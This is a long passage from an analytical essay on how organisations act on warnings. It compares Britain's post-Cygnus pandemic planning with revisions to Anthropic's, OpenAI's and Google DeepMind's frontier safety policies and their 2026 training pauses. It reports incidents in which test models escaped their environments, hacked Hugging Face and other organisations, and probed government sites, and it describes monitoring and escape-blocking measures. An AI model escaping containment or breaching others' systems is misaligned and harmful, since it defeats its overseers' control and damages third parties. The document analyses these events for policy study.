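Cygnus, Pam and Crimson Contagion are famous because similar disasters followed them. In March 2015 officials in England tested whether hospitals could handle several Ebola patients at once, and found serious problems. The health service soon set up a programme for dangerous infectious diseases, which led to four specialist centres, each with two beds for patients with airborne diseases. Hallett counts this as a success for small outbreaks. Hardly anyone remembers the exercise, since Britain had only three Ebola cases and the disease did not spread.

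A list of famous exercises therefore leaves out lessons that organisations acted on in time, as well as warnings about disasters that never came. This makes exercises look better at predicting disasters, and governments more negligent, than they are. Hindsight also makes the right priority seem obvious. Two of the Inquiry's experts said it would have been unreasonable to expect full preparation for an unknown disease on the scale of Covid-19, and Hallett agreed.

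A fairer study would cover every major exercise in a given decade, whatever happened afterwards, and count how many recommendations each government had completed after two years. Researchers will be able to do this if the British government keeps its promise to publish findings every year.

### Owners, deadlines and checks

Many exercise reports make it hard to hold anyone responsible. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) asked seven departments to jointly review how to manage large numbers of deaths. In its next lesson, on prisons, it called for "further work" without saying who should do it. *Seven reports*, by Cygnus Reports, a campaign that fought to get such documents released, makes a similar complaint about most of the exercises it examined.

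Naming an owner and a deadline is sensible but not enough. The Readiness Board had two departments in charge, a written work plan and a deadline, and still fell two years behind, while the seven departments did complete some of their joint task. The finished work also tended to be cheaper than the unfinished work. Civil servants can draft a bill at their desks, but a care system that can absorb thousands of hospital patients needs staff and buildings, which an owner without a budget could not have provided.

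The clearest weakness was that nothing happened when the board missed its deadline. The ministers it reported to had stopped meeting, and outsiders didn't know about the delays, so they couldn't complain. By contrast, Hallett gave four governments six months to respond to the 2024 report, and they had done so by 17 January 2025, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module*. Writing a response is much easier than building a testing system, so this is only modest evidence that outside pressure works. Hallett also wants a permanent independent body to advise on preparedness, and regular reports to Parliament.

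When officials have good reason to move staff to a more urgent problem, they could record who approved pausing the existing work, what risk the pause creates and when the work will restart. In November 2018, as planning for a no-deal Brexit took precedence, the chair of the Readiness Board instead reminded members that prioritising some work should not mean deprioritising the rest.

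## How AI developers have rewritten their safety policies

AI developers have tried to decide in advance how to respond to warnings of serious risk by writing frontier safety frameworks, whereas British officials after Exercise Cygnus had to decide once they had already received a warning. Each version of a framework is dated, so anyone can compare what a company promised when a danger seemed distant with what it promised as the danger came closer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the longest record, with nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

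### A promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) built its *Responsible Scaling Policy* around "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models that existed then. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help. Each higher level required stronger protection against misuse and theft.

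Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. It would test a model each time the computing power behind it had effectively grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning slightly before a model became dangerous. If a model set off a warning and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the warning proved false, it could write a better test; otherwise training would stay stopped until the safeguards were in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its announcement of the policy described the commitment to pause more softly, saying that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause.

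In a footnote, the company also rejected the argument that competitors' dangerous models would make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It said it might loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

### The missing fourth level

In 2023 Anthropic thought it was too early to define level 4. It promised to define it, and to write tests for its warning signs, before training a level 3 model.

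In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model might help novices make biological weapons. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) then in force listed some abilities that would probably call for level 4 safeguards, such as substantially helping a state with moderate resources to develop weapons, but left those safeguards to be defined in "a future update".

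Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that Anthropic had abandoned one of its earliest promises. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later said it had defined thresholds for level 4, but Obsolete noted that the promised warning-sign tests were still missing.

Anthropic's changelog says the company decided to drop the promise on 31 March 2025, less than two months before the release. The company said that dangerous abilities don't fall into neat groups, so defining each level in advance added needless complexity. Instead, it would review its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

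A model can be close to dangerous in biology and far from it in hacking, which is a reason to drop the levels. Anthropic could still have kept the tests by publishing separate warning signs for each ability. Replacing a deadline with an undated update also looks like procrastination. But the company installed the level 3 safeguards without being sure that the model needed them. Managers trying to avoid the problem could more easily have declared the model safe.

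Anthropic made another late change on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release. It narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer had to prevent theft of its models by sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can get access to the systems that run them. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from the few employees who might be able to steal one. This may be correct, but a company that relaxes a rule just before it applies invites the suspicion that it could not comply, even if it publishes a good reason.

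### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry must do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it originally defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

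- *It is clearly ahead.* If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead.
- *Its competitors are careful.* If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

This does not cover a race in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless, so Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case.

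The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. This overstates the policy, which lets Anthropic stop but doesn't require it to. The company made this clearer in April 2026, when it wrote in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, though outsiders can't check whether it has strongly considered a pause.

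In exchange, Anthropic accepted more scrutiny:

- It publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* of dated goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". One was to build an internal method of finding ways round its safeguards that would match everything found by the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished this about three months early. Anthropic sets and grades these goals itself.
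- Every three to six months it publishes a *Risk Report*, which has to explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks. If its case depends heavily on competitors' models being dangerous anyway, two bodies must approve the report: its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it created to hold itself accountable.
- Outside experts must review a report that covers a highly capable model if the public version leaves out important information. They see a nearly complete copy, can have no financial interest in Anthropic, and may publish their disagreements. They can't block a release.

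The table compares the three versions.

| | September 2023 (1.0) | May 2025 (2.2) | February 2026 (3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Use temporary measures; if these aren't enough, withdraw the model or delete it; pause training of models at least as capable until security is ready | Delay only if clearly ahead, or if all close competitors have contained the risk |
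| A competitor is careless | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | May lower safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation | No promise to delay |
| The next level of danger | Define it before training models at the present level | Some thresholds defined, safeguards left for later | No fixed list of safeguards; developers should make a strong case for safety |

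### Anthropic's reasons

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its safety policy, it reported that some of its hopes for the policy had been met and others had failed. The policy had led Anthropic's staff to build better safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months.

One problem was competition. Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

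Governments had also moved slowly. Anthropic had expected that a model reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together. California, New York and the European Union began to require developers to publish safety policies, but the US federal government put competitiveness and growth first. Anthropic thought a single company might be unable to implement the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that nobody could yet secure a model against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

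Finally, Anthropic found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue from those tests that the risk was low. But a model that passes a quick test may still be of little use to someone trying to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time the trials finish.

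GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a further justification. The old policy gave a company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because it would then have to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. The bank lending officers in McNamara and colleagues' study had a similar reason not to downgrade borrowers. Anthropic could have used the same remedy by keeping its promise to pause and letting outsiders decide when a model had crossed a threshold.

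### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

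This defence is weaker against somebody who relied on the 2023 policy than against somebody who read the later versions closely. The 2023 policy included a procedure for changing it, but Anthropic expected most changes to be small, and the emergency exception was far too narrow to cover ordinary competition. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

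The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the critics' case at length. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the old rules. But he argues that the company broke important promises people had relied on, and that this makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. In a companion post with the same main title, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

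A critic who commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled talking about the subject with many Anthropic employees, who in almost every conversation described the policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. This is one person's memory, but if it is accurate, employees made the policy sound more binding to outsiders than it was, since the company had the right to revise it.

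Both sides can be right about the past, since a company can make a real promise and keep the power to withdraw it. The critics' point about trust matters more for the future. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safeguards only if it has strong evidence of them, so the policy depends on developers convincing one another that they are being careful. Competitors will need similar evidence about Anthropic, and having dropped a promise makes its assurances less convincing.

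### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat a careless competitor

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

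Google DeepMind was less specific in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own use of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's provision was the easiest to check because the company would have to announce any use of it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is stricter in one respect, because the company promises not to weaken its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. The companies can change any of these provisions, as Anthropic did with its own.

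The companies rely on an argument about *marginal risk*, the risk that one more model adds to the danger already present. If a terrorist can already get dangerous instructions from a competitor's unguarded model, a second unguarded model adds little risk, so its developer can say that strong safeguards would achieve little. But if five companies all reason like this, each can use the other four to justify weak safeguards. OpenAI's requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the careless competitor limits the damage, though a company could meet it with safeguards only slightly better than the worst.

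The argument is also weaker when the danger is that a company loses control of its own model, rather than that someone misuses it. A person who wants to misuse AI needs only one unguarded model, but each badly controlled model is a separate hazard, and a competitor's carelessness does not make another company's model safer.

### Applying conflict theory to the changes

The table relates the main changes to conflict theory's questions about risk, hope and time, and to the test for distinguishing avoidance from justified persistence.

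| Change | Beliefs Anthropic expressed | The test for avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: promise to pause | Serious risks ahead; workable safeguards likely; time to prepare | Good: regular tests, a stated trigger and a plan to afford a pause |
| March 2025: no deadline for defining the next level | Serious risks ahead; no sign of lost hope | Worse: a weaker trigger and no published comparison of alternatives |
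| February 2026: no general promise to pause | Serious risks in both continuing and pausing alone; little hope of the strongest safeguards without others' help | Mixed: more reporting and outside review, but narrower triggers and no stated plan to afford a pause |

In February 2026 Anthropic described a decision dilemma almost exactly as Janis and Mann define one. In their theory, how people respond to a dilemma depends on whether they have hope of finding a good solution. Anthropic doubted that it could meet the highest standards alone, which should lead to avoidance. But it also called effective government action "both necessary and achievable", which should encourage it to look for ways to bring that about.

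The rewrite also changed Anthropic's strategy less than it might appear, because the company kept developing stronger models. The new reports and goals revise that strategy only to the extent that they change the company's spending, products or timetable.

### Three explanations

#### Avoidance

Some of Anthropic's reasoning resembles buck-passing. The company set out measures that would keep catastrophic risk low, declined to commit to them alone, and looked to governments and the rest of the industry to bring them about. But it also complained that governments were slow, which makes relying on them harder to defend.

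The claim that a paused company could no longer "advance the public benefit" resembles bolstering, since it makes continuing to sell AI sound like a public service. The timing is also suspicious, because two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior AI researcher, one of its thresholds. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that such assessments were "more subjective than we would like". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic had concluded that it had met its newer threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

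But bolstering also involves playing down the danger, and Anthropic mostly didn't do that. It promised to say when its models posed significant risks, even if competitors' models were just as dangerous. This is only modest evidence against avoidance, because an organisation can publish risk reports without becoming better able to deal with the risks. Hallett found that Britain's emergency planners had produced documents instead of capacity.

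#### A reasoned revision

Anthropic gave specific reasons, said which of its hopes had failed, and changed its safety policy before reaching the levels it doubted it could meet. It also said it had rejected the option of defining levels 4 and 5 so loosely that it could easily comply. People determined to avoid the issue might well have chosen that option, because it would have let them technically keep the promise.

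Anthropic had already considered competitors in 2023, however, and decided that their conduct was no excuse. Since then, it had learned that governments were slow and the tests unclear. These are good reasons to redesign the thresholds and lobby harder, but they don't obviously justify giving up the general promise to pause. Anthropic could, for instance, have promised a pause of limited length, or a delay to releases while research continued. Its directors may have examined such options carefully, but the company didn't discuss them in its announcement.

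#### No good option for a single company

Competition alone might explain the change, without any psychological cause. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% if two developers both race, 9% if only one slows down, and 2% if both do. A company that slowed down alone would lose much of its business to reduce the risk by one percentage point, whereas an agreement to slow down together would reduce it by eight. Calm, well-informed directors could therefore decide to keep racing while they sought an agreement. Anthropic goes further and argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, which in this example would mean a risk above 10% when only one company slows down.

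This explanation fits the similar provisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which face the same pressure. It also explains why Anthropic still promises to delay, but only when it is clearly ahead or its competitors are careful, since a delay would then hurt it less or achieve more.

But competition doesn't make every delay pointless. The example treats slowing down as a single choice, when a company could stop for a month to fix a known flaw and fall only slightly behind. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic later delayed training its next model by six weeks, although it still had competitors. The argument is stronger against a long pause than against a short one.

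Competition and avoidance can also occur together, because people may stop looking for a better option even when their pessimism is well founded. For example, directors may be right that their company can't stop the race, but then overlook smaller things it could do.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Outsiders can't tell from published policies which explanation is correct, because a board could approve the same text whether it had weighed every option or refused to think about the subject. The reasons in these policies, like those in the Rock Island's letters to shareholders, are the ones the company chose to give.

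Minutes and early drafts would help most in judging whether Anthropic revised its safety policy carefully or defensively. If staff estimated the downsides of pauses of different lengths before leaders decided that pausing unilaterally would do harm, that would support a reasoned revision. If the estimates came afterwards, or were never made, avoidance would be more likely. It would also help to know when the rewrite began and how leaders treated employees who opposed it.

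Directors' private estimates of risk could help to distinguish bolstering from competitive pressure. If directors were bolstering, their estimates would probably fall as the thresholds approached, without new evidence to justify the change. Directors constrained by competition could still believe the danger was large and vote to continue anyway.

A binding rule on every developer would be a stronger test. If governments required all of Anthropic's competitors to meet the standards it recommends for the industry, Anthropic could no longer argue that slowing down would give the lead to a more careless developer. If it then supported the rule and accepted the delays, that would suggest competition had probably been the main obstacle. If it found new reasons to carry on, the critics' suspicions would seem much more justified.

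## What AI developers did after the warnings of 2026

In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, the worst dangers of AI were still mostly forecasts. From July, developers also had to respond to things their own models had done. Their conduct since then is better evidence of how they respond to warnings than their written policies are, although outsiders know about it mostly from the companies themselves.

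### July: incidents and a letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents that other developers soon reported. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations. Meta followed with its own disclosure in early August. In September, after enquiries from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

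The incidents were warnings because a more capable model that got out in the same way could do far more damage. In its review, Anthropic looked for evidence that could embarrass it, which is one sign of a careful decision.

In the same month, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that developers might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They thought that competition discouraged every company from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet had the means to slow all of them together.

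The letter's signatories included staff and some of their bosses, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

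### The first training pauses

OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. A second reason for caution was that OpenAI had decided on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy.

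OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring. Automated detectors now monitor what a model does and send anything suspicious for slower, more thorough checks. If these find a probable breach of an important security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

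This rule has a clear trigger, a deadline and people responsible for acting, which few promises in the companies' safety policies do. One weakness is that the research team helps decide whether an alarm is false, even though its own work stops if the alarm is real.

About two weeks later, Anthropic said that after two incidents in July it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. It had built a tool to block apparent escape attempts and had cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, but that began in April, before the incidents.

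Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan the pauses were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Neither company had said beforehand what would make it stop training or for how long, so outsiders could not tell whether two weeks was enough.

### A resignation, an essay and a second pause

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned on 8 September and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times reported that workers at several companies then urged their executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its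 competitors.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers had to improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the effort. The essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that democratic governments work with industry to control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek an agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls (later summarised in Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic committed itself to the first of these steps without waiting for anyone else, though it was also the step least likely to slow the company down.

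About a week later, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the company's second pause in three months. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. In that time, OpenAI had its own AI agents attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found.

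The second incident showed that the summer's repairs were incomplete. In October two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported more weaknesses that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

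OpenAI's critics also questioned how quickly it had restarted training after the Hugging Face breach. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the company's restructuring, pointed out that state attorneys general had obtained commitments from OpenAI about this kind of safety decision.

### The White House accord and outside evaluators

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

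Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its own models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies do not share an auditor or a testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

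After Exercise Cygnus, Britain's Pandemic Flu Readiness Board missed its deadlines without consequences. The accord usefully names people who should act on a warning, but a company that ignored its auditor would not be breaking a law.

On 15 October, Anthropic gave six employees of the AI evaluator METR company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without approval, apart from limited redactions to protect information such as customer data. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators get less access, and some need Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI promised a similar arrangement and announced its first embedded evaluators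 in November.

Threat rigidity theory predicts that an organisation under threat will take in information from fewer sources. Two companies did the opposite, although the access they gave was limited. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. It also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Outsiders therefore got a more serious warning than Anthropic itself might have given, but could not fully check it.

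Meanwhile, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all kept releasing new models that autumn. OpenAI announced Astra in early September, when its president discussed it in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. The company halted the rollout of an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, but had moved on to GPT-6.2 by late November. Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations in October and announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

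### The announcements of 30 November

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off its next major training run from November to January. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects continued, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not yet meet its standards, and limited internal use of another model while testing continued.

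Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day wait before it uses a more capable new model to help build the next one. Without the wait, a new model could start improving its successor before anyone had properly examined the new model itself. The wait matters more as AI does more of the work. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August.

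The company was also moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of the dozens it had already moved, and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. Mathur explains in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considered six weeks substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

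Amodei still rejected a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He called instead for a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build others, and allowing regulators to block training as well as releases.

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. Altman and Brockman wanted developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, which they could relax as safeguards improved. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as calling this a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. The proposal left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play, according to InfoCom's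 *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and invited every other leading developer to promise the same. According to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026), they cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards.

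### How to measure a limit

Developers need a shared way to measure models before they can follow a common limit. Pachocki proposed one on 22 November, in an essay described by *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). He thought AI might help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, so he argued that developers should promise not to cross a first limit until they could understand and monitor their models better.

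Pachocki wanted to base the limit partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4.

He also published figures showing OpenAI's progress, which helped competitors see where the company stood. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for sharing them despite this but pointed out two flaws. Perplexity reflects only a model's initial training, and differences in how companies build their models make the scores hard to compare. Pachocki had acknowledged both. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures.

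On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own figures. He agreed that sharing such data was useful but argued the measure was a poor basis for a limit. The table shows some of the OpenAI models he discussed, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. "Loss" is another way of expressing perplexity, and the capability score comes from an internal Anthropic index.

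| Model | Loss after initial training (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.9 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that limiting initial training would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning. That would be unfortunate, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified their reinforcement learning as one source of the summer's incidents.

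Computing power may be no better as a measure. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold California uses to decide which developers its law covers. He preferred to combine checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, resident auditors and a waiting period before internal use.

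The figures support Kaplan's objection well, and he suggested alternatives, so he does not seem to have been arguing about measures to put off a decision. The exchange also began to provide evidence about how competitors are behaving, which Anthropic's February policy needed. That evidence will be much more useful if outsiders can check it.

### Whether the steps were too small

Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, welcomed Amodei's essay but thought it did not go far enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), he and his colleagues estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay and most of the progress that goes into the next AI model still happens. They suspect that their own model slightly understates the effect.

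Waiting periods did better in their model. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait while AI took over more and more of its research, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are median estimates, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

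Amodei's claim that a six-week delay is substantial and Lifland's claim that it achieves little can both be true. A company that launches a product six weeks late loses six weeks of sales, even if its researchers keep working. The delay may therefore be expensive for Anthropic without giving the world much more time.

The deeper disagreement is about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks that with the right choices developers can make the risks very small. Lifland's group thinks this would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. It therefore wants to pause AI research immediately and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If the group is right, a company could take every step Amodei announced and still be unprepared.

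Other critics find the essay self-serving. Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which the company shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's idea of the top is "woefully inadequate" and that the argument gives the company a reason to keep racing. Amodei admits that leading the field speeds it up, and that a company can set an example without being in the lead.

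An argument that justifies what a company already wants to do could easily be bolstering, but it could also be correct, and Amodei gives an example of how it works. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and it is better evidence that good practices spread than that building the most powerful models is necessary.

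### Words, local fixes and changes of strategy

A *local fix* repairs a particular weakness but leaves the strategy largely unchanged. The table separates local fixes from changes of strategy and from statements without action.

| Response | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing the July letter | Words | The letter asked the government to act and required nothing of the companies |
| White House accord | Mostly words so far | Each company chooses its own auditor and tests |
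| OpenAI's two training pauses | Local fix | The company resumed training after strengthening its defences |
| New monitoring and internet restrictions | Local fix | They make the existing plan safer |
| Embedded evaluators | Local fix to oversight | Evaluators can criticise the strategy but can't change it |
| Anthropic's training and release delays | Small change of strategy | They alter its timetable and products |
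| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Small change of strategy, if it lasts | It slows the use of AI to build AI, but is still an experiment |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Words | The limits have no agreed values and no one to enforce them |

Local fixes can still be important. OpenAI's repairs were costly and delayed its research, and a company whose models can escape should fix that before it does anything else. Proposals can also matter a great deal if others adopt them. But by early December, most of what the companies had done was to make their existing course safer, so counting announcements would give the false impression that the industry had changed course.

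Some of the responses are hard to classify as revision or avoidance. Moving more than 100 people to safety work changes how a company spends its money, but only if they stay there. Computing power is a better guide to priorities because developers never have enough of it. Anthropic calculated that 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety. That week ended the day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the figure provides a baseline. If Anthropic repeats the calculation, a higher share would be better evidence of a new strategy than another essay.

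### What conflict theory makes of the response

By signing the July letter, leaders at both companies publicly answered yes to conflict theory's first question, whether the present course is seriously risky. They also saw a risk that Chinese companies might overtake them if they slowed down. The Irish Times reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that the companies also feared breaking competition law if they agreed with each other to slow down.

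The answer to the third question, about hope of a better option, changed most. In February Anthropic could see no good option for a company acting alone, but a joint slowdown would let every developer be more careful without falling behind. Conflict theory predicts that leaders will search harder once they believe such an option exists, and the autumn's events fit this. By early December Anthropic had proposed three ways to measure the pace of AI, OpenAI had proposed perplexity as a measure, and each company had published data it would normally have kept secret. The accord may also have helped, since its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, though it does not exempt them from competition law.

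Proposing a joint slowdown also gives a company a good excuse to avoid the problem. Each developer can say, as Altman did in September, that it is willing to slow down as soon as the others do, and then wait. A company's actions while it waits are therefore more informative than its offer. Anthropic delayed a training run without a promise from any other developer, which is evidence against pure buck-passing. OpenAI's September pause is weaker evidence because OpenAI had a security problem to fix.

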